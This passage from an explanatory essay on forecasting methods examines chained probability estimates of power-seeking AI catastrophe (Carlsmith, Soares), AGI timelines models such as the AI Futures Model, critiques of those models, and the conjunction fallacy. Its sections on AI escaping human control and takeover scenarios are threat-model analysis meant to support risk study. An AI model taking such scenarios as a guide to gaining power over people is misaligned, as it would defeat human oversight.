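The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps, whose probabilities multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. They differed most on the fourth and fifth, which multiply to 1.25% for them and 26% for him. So they disagreed more about whether people will stop dangerous AI from doing enormous harm than about whether people will build it. Carlsmith expected early failures to serve as warnings, and noted that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of humans losing control. But he was pessimistic about international cooperation and expected less cautious developers to put pressure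 on the others.

The last step is largely an ethical judgement about how bad a future run by AI would be. Replacing the superforecasters' estimate for that step with Carlsmith's 95% would raise the product of their estimates to only 0.5%.

The superforecasters put the chance of all six steps happening together at 1%, five times the product of their median estimates for the individual steps. Multiplying medians may explain part of the gap, as with the AGI forecasts earlier, but people may also arrive at a lower overall probability when they estimate each step separately.

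In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the steps. Greater confidence in AI progress can't fully explain the increase, because even with the first two steps at 100%, the product is only 9.9%. He must also have raised a later step or given more weight to catastrophes that skip one. He had called his original product a lower bound because it left out such catastrophes, and had suggested adding one or two percentage points. He also didn't want readers to rely on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

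### Ten steps to transformative AGI

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used the same method to argue that very powerful AI is unlikely to arrive soon. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor, and they count it as arriving by 2043 only if companies are using it on a large scale by then. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at a drug company, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a good record in forecasting contests.

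| Step, by 2043 | Chance given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Doing one person's work costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Companies produce enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't delay AGI past 2043 | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause such a delay, for example by urging caution | 90% |
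| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The 16% for cost is the lowest of the probabilities and the easiest to examine. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate how much computation a human brain performs, and give an 80% chance that AGI will need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more than that. They think computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and will improve at most 100-fold in 15 years. AGI that needs as much computation as a brain would then still cost about 1,000 times too much, so to be affordable it would have to need 1,000 times less. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of that is about 17% in this simplified calculation, close to their 16%.

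The result depends heavily on whether the brain is a good guide to what AGI requires. If the best guess for that requirement were 1,000 times lower, the chance of meeting the cost target would be about 50%, and the product would rise to 1.2%.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely" acknowledges that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, and invites readers to substitute their own estimates. A reader who put every step at 80% would get 11%. The judges of the contest it was written for had given AGI by 2043 a chance of roughly 10% to 45%.

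### How do the steps look in 2026?

The AI progress of 2025 and 2026 is mostly relevant to the early steps of both chains. Given the gains on software tasks described earlier, Carlsmith's 65% for the first step looks low. The LEAP panel's answers from spring 2026 imply roughly a 60% chance of AGI by 2065, and Carlsmith's first step is arguably easier to satisfy, because the AI has to excel at only some important tasks. Raising his probabilities for the first two steps to 90% and 95% and keeping the rest would give a product of 8.4%.

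AI's ability to complete longer software tasks is much weaker evidence of whether companies can align AI or contain it after a failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes high uncertainty about the risks from the most capable systems. Progress could also affect the later steps indirectly. Carlsmith argued that rapid improvement leaves less time to learn from early failures, so someone who now expects faster progress might reasonably raise their probability for the fifth step as well.

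The same progress makes little difference to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's total. Setting both software steps to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives only 1.7%. The LEAP panel's rough forecast was a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference comes from LEAP's definition, which leaves out physical work and large-scale use and allows a higher cost. But removing the steps for cost, robots, and chips and electricity still gives only about 9% by 2043. The rest of the gap comes from the probabilities for the two software steps, which now look too low, and from the chance that something derails progress.

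### The multi-stage fallacy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers this way of forecasting a mistake, which critics call the *multi-stage fallacy*. The entry *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* gives an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver reasoned that Trump had to pass six stages with at best a 50% chance at each, which gives an overall chance of at most 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

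By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers for the last two implied at most a 25% chance of winning, but Trump was trading at 75% in prediction markets. A candidate who gets through four difficult stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so the estimate for each later stage should have been higher than Silver's 50%. Keeping Silver's numbers for the first four stages and using 75% for the last two together gives 4.7%, about three times his estimate. According to the entry, a low estimate in 2015 may still have been reasonable, and Trump's later success doesn't refute it.

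It is hard to imagine an earlier step in the chain as vividly as if it had happened. A forecaster told to assume that AI has done $1 trillion of damage may just add that assumption to a picture of today's governments, instead of imagining a world in which those governments have already failed to prevent a disaster.

People also avoid probabilities close to 100%, partly because they have learned that overconfidence is a common error. This lowers the final probability more as the chain gets longer, so someone who wants a low answer can get one by adding steps. For example, ten steps at 98% multiply to 82%, but ten steps at 90% multiply to 35%.

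Finally, a step may not be necessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include a step requiring AGI to learn faster than people, because many human skills take years to acquire. But if researchers had the right algorithms by 2030, an AI could spend ten years learning a profession, and companies could then copy the trained AI. That would be slow and might not work for every job, but the forecast's total probability should include any chance of success by this route.

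They reply that their steps are general enough to cover the realistic routes, and that their estimates take earlier steps into account. They raised their estimates for building chip factories and power plants because a world close to AGI would invest far more in both. They also raised the risk of war and regulation, because governments may react badly to a rival's AGI or to mass unemployment. A forecaster who forgot to condition the war and regulation steps on the earlier ones would get too high a probability.

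Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method after Yudkowsky criticised Kaufman's estimate of whether *cryonics*, freezing people after death to revive them later, will work. Kaufman agrees that people find it hard to imagine earlier steps fully, and thinks this is a reason to trust such predictions less. But businesses use the same method to predict how many visitors to a website will eventually buy something, and he says it works much better than guessing the final figure. Those businesses can usually measure each step, whereas nobody has data on how often humanity contains a power-seeking AI. Neither Kaufman's examples nor Silver's mistake shows whether the method makes forecasts of such events better or worse.

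### Is catastrophe the default?

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He warned that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the multi-step format.

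Carlsmith's appendix contains a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiplies to about 5%. He deliberately made the versions consistent instead of estimating this one separately, so their agreement is not good evidence against Soares. But the format can't account for most of the disagreement, because Soares himself got 77% from three steps and 69% from six. The longer chain lowered his answer, as he had predicted, but only by eight percentage points.

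Soares also objected to treating survival as whatever happens when the chain to catastrophe breaks. In Carlsmith's argument, humanity avoids this catastrophe if any one of six things fails to happen. Soares thinks that survival is the outcome that requires several things to go right. He offered an example, without endorsing the numbers:

- a 50% chance of at least 20 years to prepare
- a 75% chance that alignment is fairly easy
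- a 60% chance that researchers take it seriously and are competent

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks that to avoid it, developers would have to solve alignment, manage their own organisations well, and find a way to use AGI to stop anyone else's from destroying the world. If humanity needs all three, its chance of survival is 22.5%.

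Carlsmith replied that humanity might well survive without all three conditions. For instance, a moderately competent research community could solve an easy version of the problem, and 20 years may not be necessary. If the chance of survival were 30% when at least one condition fails, the total chance would be 22.5% + 0.3 × 77.5%, or about 46%. A chain of conditions for survival can therefore also leave out some of the ways humanity could survive.

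Carlsmith's chain gives a 5% chance of catastrophe, and Soares's example gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Every future must contain one or the other, so someone who accepted both sets of numbers would still have to explain the remaining 72.5%. They would have to decide how much of it comes from catastrophes that skip one of Carlsmith's steps, and how much from people surviving without meeting Soares's conditions.

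Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that, in a model where humanity has several layers of protection, someone with no information about the layers should give doom a higher probability than first seems right, because of how the layers relate to each other.

Carlsmith also argued that some claims do require many things to happen, such as the prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Multiplying the conditional probabilities is the right way to see how unlikely this is. Commenting on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that leaving a claim in one piece can hide how much it requires. That may lead to the opposite error, too high a probability, since people tend to overrate detailed stories, as a later section explains.

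He agreed with Soares that one underlying cause could make several steps likely together, and he thought the forecaster should then name that cause and estimate its probability separately. The possible causes he listed included very rapid AI progress, general incompetence in how society responds, and Yudkowsky being right about AI in general. He was also considering a higher number for his fifth step, because AI able to do $1 trillion of damage might often be able to take over completely. A higher number would fit his later revision.

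### When the probabilities are uncertain too

Suppose a forecaster thinks that a common cause gives two steps either a 10% chance each or a 90% chance each, and that the two cases are equally likely. The forecaster's overall probability for each step is then 50%.

| How the two chances are related | Possible products | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1%, 9%, 9% or 81% | 25% |
| Always the same | 1% or 81% | 41% |
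| Always opposite | 9% | 9% |

The average is the forecaster's probability that both steps happen. If the two steps always have the same chance, the first step's success is strong evidence that both chances were 90%, so it should raise the forecast for the second step from 50% to 82%. Multiplying 50% by 82% gives the 41%. A forecaster who kept the second step at 50% would get 25% and make the failure to update that Yudkowsky describes.

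The error grows with the length of the chain. With six such steps, multiplying the 50% chances gives 1.6%, but if one underlying cause sets all six chances at 10% or 90%, the correct answer is about 27%. Steps can also be negatively correlated, as in the last row of the table. For instance, if whatever makes AGI likely also raises the chance of a war that would stop it, the probability that every step happens is lower than it would be for independent steps.

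Even when the steps are independent, the median product is 9%, below the average of 25%. Multiplying uncertain numbers typically produces many low results and a few very high ones, which pull up the average. The main dispute over a well-known essay on AI risk was which of the two figures a forecaster should report.

### Did *Dissolving AI Risk* make the risk smaller?

Alex Bates, writing online as Froolow, estimated in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that the risk of a catastrophe from AI escaping human control was about 1.6%. He entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a foundation that estimated the risk at 15% if AGI is invented.

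Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts, about steps based on Carlsmith's. He then combined different people's answers at random into many artificial forecasts and treated each as a world we might live in. The risk was below 1% in about a third of these worlds and above 35% in about 8%. He concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

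He summarised the worlds with the *geometric mean of the odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product. Converted back into a probability, it was 1.6%, while the ordinary average of the probabilities was 9.65%.

A critic who worked at the FTX Foundation objected in the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* that the lower figure is the wrong one to use for a bet. Suppose your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and you gain $80 if you win and lose $20 if you don't. The bet is worth taking whenever your chance of winning is above 20%. Your overall chance is 25%, so you would gain $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of about 9%, so using it would lead you to refuse the bet.

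The critic is right, because by the law of total probability, someone who is unsure which world they live in should use the ordinary average. On Bates's data, that average is six times his headline figure. The geometric mean is easier to justify for combining estimates from several forecasters answering the same question, and Bates's data did come from a survey. He could have used the geometric mean to combine people's answers to each step, as the critic suggested, and then taken the ordinary average over the remaining uncertainty.

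Bates replied that the choice of average wasn't his main point, and that a single number hides the difference between low-risk and high-risk worlds. He wanted funders to spend more on finding out which kind we live in. That is good advice if researchers can tell them apart, and it applies the idea of value of information discussed earlier.

But the share of low-risk worlds depends on how the forecaster divides up the uncertainty. The critic showed this with a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball from a series of urns. That 10% could come from an even chance of a 1% risk or a 19% risk. It could also come from a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk and a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk. In the second version, you very probably face a tiny risk, but your overall risk is still 10%.

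Mixing different people's answers also treats the steps as independent. If people who think alignment is difficult also tend to think misaligned AI is hard to stop, mixing removes that correlation and could make the average too low. Bates's survey has some evidence against a strong multi-stage fallacy, because people's direct estimates of the overall risk were close to the product of their estimates for each step. This was not true of the superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions. However, many of Bates's respondents may have already known Carlsmith's argument and tried to be consistent.

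Lohn (2026) also thinks policymakers need more than one probability. His Georgetown University policy brief, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends other ways of describing uncertainty because there is little evidence for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

### From a chain to a network

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried to represent the links between uncertainties directly. Its members started with Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about AI safety and expanded it into a network of questions about how researchers might build very capable AI, how quickly it could improve, whether training could give it unintended goals, and how people might lose control of it.

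In such a network, the answer to one question can affect the answers to several others, and several routes can lead to the same catastrophe. For example, the speed of AI progress can affect both how much time researchers have for alignment and how well governments respond to an accident. A computer can calculate the probability of each possible combination of answers and add up the probabilities of those that end in catastrophe. This method accounts for both common causes and alternative routes, and a user can change one assumption and see how the result changes. The simulation models in the next section work in much the same way.

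A network needs many more judgements than a chain. A yes-or-no question that depends on five others needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of answers. People may find those combinations as hard to imagine as the earlier steps in a chain, and the designers can still leave out a route nobody has thought of. MTAIR's 2022 summary report describes the network and software that can hold probabilities, but it is mainly a map of the arguments. Bates had hoped the project would replace the numbers from his survey with better ones.

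## How do simulation models combine uncertain assumptions?

Quantities such as the price of computing or the speed of research can take many values and change every year, so they are awkward to represent with a network of yes-or-no questions. Forecasters usually put them into a simulation model, a set of equations that turns assumptions into a result, such as the year AI reaches some milestone. Since nobody knows the right assumptions, forecasters run the model thousands of times with different ones.

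### Monte Carlo forecasting

In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, the forecaster gives each uncertain input a probability distribution. A computer draws one value from each distribution, runs the model, records the result and starts again. If the milestone arrives by 2030 in 30% of the runs, the forecast is a 30% chance that it arrives by then.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a model simple enough to run by hand. It predicts when an *automated coder* will arrive, meaning AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model uses *coding uplift*, the number of times faster that AI makes engineers at such companies. It assumes that the gain from AI, which is the uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate:

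months = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. The first run below uses his medians, and the other four use invented draws.

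| Run | Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months until automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4 months | 15 | 11 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 8 months | 30 | 47 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6 months | 40 | 28 |

The median of these five runs is 28 months. With 10,000 runs, a result of 30% would have a sampling error of about half a percentage point, but more runs can't correct a badly chosen distribution.

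Much of the uncertainty here is about the present. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for current uplift, while a survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4. With his other two estimates unchanged, the automated coder would arrive in 44 months if current uplift is 1.04 and in 13 months if it is 4. Raising the uplift needed from 20 to 32 adds less than four months.

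### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the same approach in a 2020 report on when AI might become transformative, which she defined as having at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, then forecast when someone could afford that much.

Cotra based her estimates on several comparisons with biology, or *anchors*. A human brain may perform about 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood. All the animal brains in evolutionary history may have performed about 10⁴¹. For three of the anchors between these extremes, Cotra assumed a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. These three differed in how long the network has to act before its performance can be judged.

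The weights in the table are Cotra's. The chances are invented, to show how the anchors combine.

| Anchor | Weight | Chance that enough computation is affordable by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 5% | 95% |
| Neural network, short feedback | 20% | 85% |
| Neural network, medium feedback | 30% | 55% |
| Neural network, long feedback | 15% | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 50% |
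| Evolution | 10% | 5% |
| None of these | 10% | 0% |

The weighted average is 47%. Cotra left 10% for the possibility that none of the anchors was right. That weight never contributed to the forecast, so the total could not exceed 90% however cheap computing became. Spreading the 10% over the six anchors in proportion to their weights would raise the figure in this example to 52% and move the median from after 2040 to before it.

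The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the report's median as 2050. Nobody can score that forecast yet, but its inputs now seem to underestimate the pace of progress. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. Tom Davidson's later model, which also used biological anchors but added the effect of AI on AI research, originally gave 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, updating it for faster growth in computing and better algorithms gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

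The group thinks forecasts based on the brain have a surprisingly good record. It points to Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who predicted around 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. But those dates haven't passed yet, and the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrongly predicted in 1988 that it would arrive by 2010.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project now relies on measurements of AI systems instead of comparisons with the brain. Its main model, first published in December 2025, measures progress by *effective compute*, which is the computation used to train the best AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Doubling either one doubles effective compute. The simulation repeats these steps:

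1. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do. The share rises along an S-shaped curve.
2. The model combines human and AI work on all the tasks into a total amount of coding labour.
3. Coding labour and the computation available for experiments determine how many experiments the company can run.
4. The number of experiments, multiplied by *research taste* (skill at choosing and interpreting them), gives the research effort.
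5. Research effort improves the software, which raises effective compute.

The second step limits how much AI can help before it can do nearly every coding task. In the December version, one coding task is a poor substitute for another, so the tasks AI can't do limit total coding labour. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks, supplying 100 times as much labour as people put into them, and all the programmers move to the other half. With the model's default setting, total coding labour rises only 2.8-fold. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the total rises about 30-fold.

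The fifth step includes diminishing returns, because good ideas get harder to find. If S is software efficiency and R is research effort, then, in suitable units,

growth rate of S = R / S^β.

With β = 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at a constant rate. AI can supply that extra effort if its research taste improves fast enough. Suppose nothing else changes and each doubling of efficiency multiplies taste by 2^m. Each doubling then takes 13% less time than the one before if m is 1.2, and 15% more if m is 0.8.

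In 38% of the runs using Eli Lifland's December estimates, improvements in taste alone made each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last. Progress could still accelerate in such runs because companies also acquired more computing power.

The August 2026 version adds a delay because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from better software. This makes very fast progress after the automated coder less likely than before.

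### What the model draws at random

Modellers choose a distribution for each uncertain parameter. Some distributions are based on data, and the others are what the AI Futures Project calls intuitive guesses. In December, the parameter for how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour had a 90% range from 2 to 201. Modellers also choose the equations, which are the same in every run.

The model requires an estimate of how capable AI must be to count as an automated coder. The first version extrapolated METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete, and the authors guessed what length would be enough. The August version also uses coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company. Each author weights the three methods, giving the most weight to uplift, and the forecast is a mixture of the results.

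All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the methods share assumptions about computing and research, and the same people guessed the parameters for all of them. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, though they admit Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his values for uplift.

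A forecaster can also get conditional forecasts from a simulation by keeping only the runs that meet a condition. In December, 17% of all runs had feedback from research taste at least as strong as in the model behind *AI 2027*. Among the runs in which superhuman coding arrived in 2027, the share was 35%, partly because of an assumption that fast progress in coding tends to go with fast progress in research taste. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that early arrival should mean a faster takeoff. He reasoned that if superhuman coding arrives late, companies will have far more computing power by then, and progress might be extremely fast.

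### From late 2029 to mid-2028

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. These are personal forecasts, based on the model and adjusted for what it leaves out.

Some of the change came from new data. METR's revised measurements and the latest AI systems showed faster progress, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the task length required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, lowering the requirement alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. This revision depends on his judgement of what the measurements mean, and another forecaster could reasonably reject it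 while accepting all the data.

In August the group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead gave his own forecasts for the first time. His results from the model were a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

### "As fast as is technically feasible"

The AI Futures Project also clarified in August that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, for example with no government intervention to slow it down. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but its forecasters hadn't thought much about them, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. Any difference between the April and August forecasts could therefore come partly from a change in what they were forecasting.

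An unconditional forecast has to include slowdowns. Suppose someone accepts Halstead's 60% by January 2030, but thinks there is a 30% chance that laws, voluntary pauses or a war will slow development, leaving only a 20% chance of an automated coder by then. The unconditional forecast is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%.

The median moves from before January 2030 to after it, though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about the technology.

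Even this estimate may be too high. If governments tend to intervene when progress is fast, a lack of intervention is evidence of slow progress, just as the lack of a pause was evidence of safer AI in the earlier example. The chance of an automated coder by 2030 in futures without intervention would then be below 60%.

### titotal's critique

The group's earlier model, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, predicted when AI would become a *superhuman coder*, a somewhat more demanding milestone than an automated coder. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, read its code and called the model bad.

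The main dispute was about a curve that received roughly 40–45% of the weight. It assumed that the length of task AI could complete would keep doubling, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

AI would therefore be able to complete tasks of any length within four years, whatever it could do at the start. When a reader changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most common arrival date was still in mid-2026, though the median was 2035. The simulation also used exactly 10% in every run, so the spread of results didn't include any uncertainty about one of the model's most influential numbers.

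titotal raised two other problems:

- **The model fitted the past badly.** Running it backwards implied that AI progress was 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters thought AI tools had sped up research by only 3% to 30%.
- **The data couldn't determine the curve.** Two curves fitted METR's 11 measurements almost equally well. By 2030, one had reached infinity and the other only a few months.

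The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admits "important limitations and a few outright errors". The model's poor fit to the past was largely due to a bug. In the simpler of the group's two models, correcting the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

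The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data, but they defended the accelerating one and said they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite task length by METR's measure, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. titotal had already argued that the curve needn't reach infinity, because an AI able to do a task that takes a person a thousand years would already be extremely powerful. I don't think either argument helps much in choosing the 10%, since a curve can accelerate at many different rates.

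The group rebuilt the model for December 2025. With Lifland's median estimates, the projected date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about one year of the change to new parameter estimates and another to slower projected growth in computing power and staff. It attributes the other three years mostly to changes in the equations, which now included diminishing returns and the computation needed for experiments, and assumed less help from AI before a superhuman coder arrives. The new model gave only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date.

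### When the model itself may be wrong

The spread of results from a simulation shows how uncertain the forecast is if the equations are right. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained how to include the chance that they aren't in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on risks with low probabilities and high stakes. For an event X,

P(X) = P(X | model sound) × P(sound) + P(X | model flawed) × P(flawed).

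Suppose a calculation gives a one-in-a-billion chance that a physics experiment will cause a disaster. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster in that case, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Lowering the calculated figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

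The second term matters less for probabilities near the middle of the range, but it can still dominate the tails of an AI forecast. Halstead's adjustments are what he would get if he thought the model had a 20% chance of being badly flawed, and in that case gave an automated coder a 20% chance by January 2030 and 40% by January 2035:

- **By 2030:** 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%
- **By 2035:** 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

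Other combinations would give the same totals. With these numbers, the chance that the milestone comes after January 2035 doubles from 10% to 20%, and 12 of those 20 percentage points come from futures where the model is flawed.

A forecaster has to judge how likely a model is to be flawed, and a flawed model can still give roughly the right date. Past errors can help with that judgement. Lifland didn't fully trust the 2025 model, so he set his own median for a superhuman coder at 2030, later than the model's December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. He made a similar but smaller adjustment to the new model because the group has tested it more thoroughly.

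### Can varying the inputs reveal a flaw?

Forecasters often change one input at a time to see how much the result moves. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that a single parameter in the AI Futures Model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets whether each doubling of task length becomes easier or harder than the last, so varying it compares curves of different shapes. This method is a good way to test a disputed assumption, but only if the model has an adjustable parameter for it.

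Varying a model's inputs can't reveal the effect of something its equations leave out. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. Trying different values for the reactions they had included would not have exposed that mistake. Similarly, the 2025 AI model included only labour, so none of its settings represented the computation needed for experiments.

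Absurd inputs can reveal more about a model than plausible ones. The nanosecond test showed that the starting point affected the accelerating curve far less than it should have. Researchers can also test a model by running it backwards and comparing the result with what happened.

Modelers can also build a second model with different equations. METR's model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't depend on task length in the same way. Having fewer parameters makes it easier to check, but it may omit something important. It predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

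Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions challenge the core assumptions of influential AI models and compare their predictions with outcomes, as researchers do in climate science and economics. But in 2025 titotal did much of this work, checking the *AI 2027* model in spare time and receiving $500 from the model's team for finding mistakes.

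## Does a detailed story make its outcome seem more likely?

The AI Futures Project's models give a range of dates, but far more people have read the group's story, *AI 2027*. A story is easier to remember than a probability distribution, and adding detail often makes it more convincing even though it can't make it more likely. For example, a war that begins with a cyberattack can't be more likely than war in general. The *conjunction fallacy* is the mistake of judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts.

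### Tversky and Kahneman's experiments

The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda to 142 undergraduates as an outspoken philosophy graduate who had worried about discrimination as a student and joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% of the students chose the second.

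Some students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a teller who isn't a feminist. To test this, the researchers had another group rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which removes most of the reason for that reading, and 82% still rated the combination higher. When students chose which statement to bet $10 on, the share choosing the combination fell to 56%. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake on the rating scale.

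Linda's case is about a person's character, but the same paper also reports tests of forecasts. In July 1982, 115 people attending a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chances of events in 1983. Some saw only an outcome, while others saw the outcome with a possible cause. A group of 245 students did the same for other events.

| Outcome in 1983 | Who answered | Outcome alone | Added cause | Outcome and cause |
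|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes the flood | 3.1% |

These are geometric means, which are less affected by very high answers than ordinary averages are. The forecasters gave an invasion and a diplomatic break together more than three times the probability they gave a diplomatic break, although the estimate for the break should have included every possible cause, including an invasion.

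Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened. If a forecaster thinks an invasion has a 1% chance of happening, and a 40% chance of leading to a break in diplomatic relations if it does, the chance of both is 0.4%. But the forecaster thinks of the 40% first and so overestimates the chance of both.

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The two groups' estimates can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. The people who read about Poland may have found the story too convincing, or the others may have overlooked Poland and guessed too low. Likewise, a reader who becomes more worried about AI after reading a detailed scenario may now be overestimating the risk, or may have underestimated it before.

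Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, so the percentages don't show how common it is in ordinary forecasting. They thought that scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is possible, but that relying mainly on them to estimate probabilities could be highly misleading.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Companies often hire scenario consultants to make managers less sure of a single future. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent about 20 years measuring the accuracy of political experts, tested whether scenarios do this and described the results in a 2005 book. He had some of those experts imagine different ways Canada might break up and different futures for the Japanese economy.

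Econlib (2006) reports that the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts also raised their estimates for events that didn't happen.

Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes usually forecast better, but in this exercise they made the larger error, especially on subjects they specialised in. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, scenarios of change inflated the estimates more than scenarios in which things stayed the same, and adding detail inflated them further.

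Dividing every number by 1.58 makes the total 100% again but doesn't correct the distortion. In an invented example, an expert first gives Canada a 70% chance of staying together and a 30% chance of breaking up. After imagining several kinds of break-up, the expert changes these to 65% and 93%, which add up to 158%. Rescaling turns them into 41% and 59%, so the chance of a break-up has nearly doubled without any new evidence.

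When Tetlock showed the experts their inconsistency, the hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts. The foxes moved towards the relative probabilities from the exercise, much as in this rescaling. According to LeCompte, there is limited evidence that the exercises made forecasts less accurate. The exercises also covered only two subjects, a small sample, and Canada could have broken up. But the probabilities totalled 158%, which is an error whether or not it did.

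### Support theory

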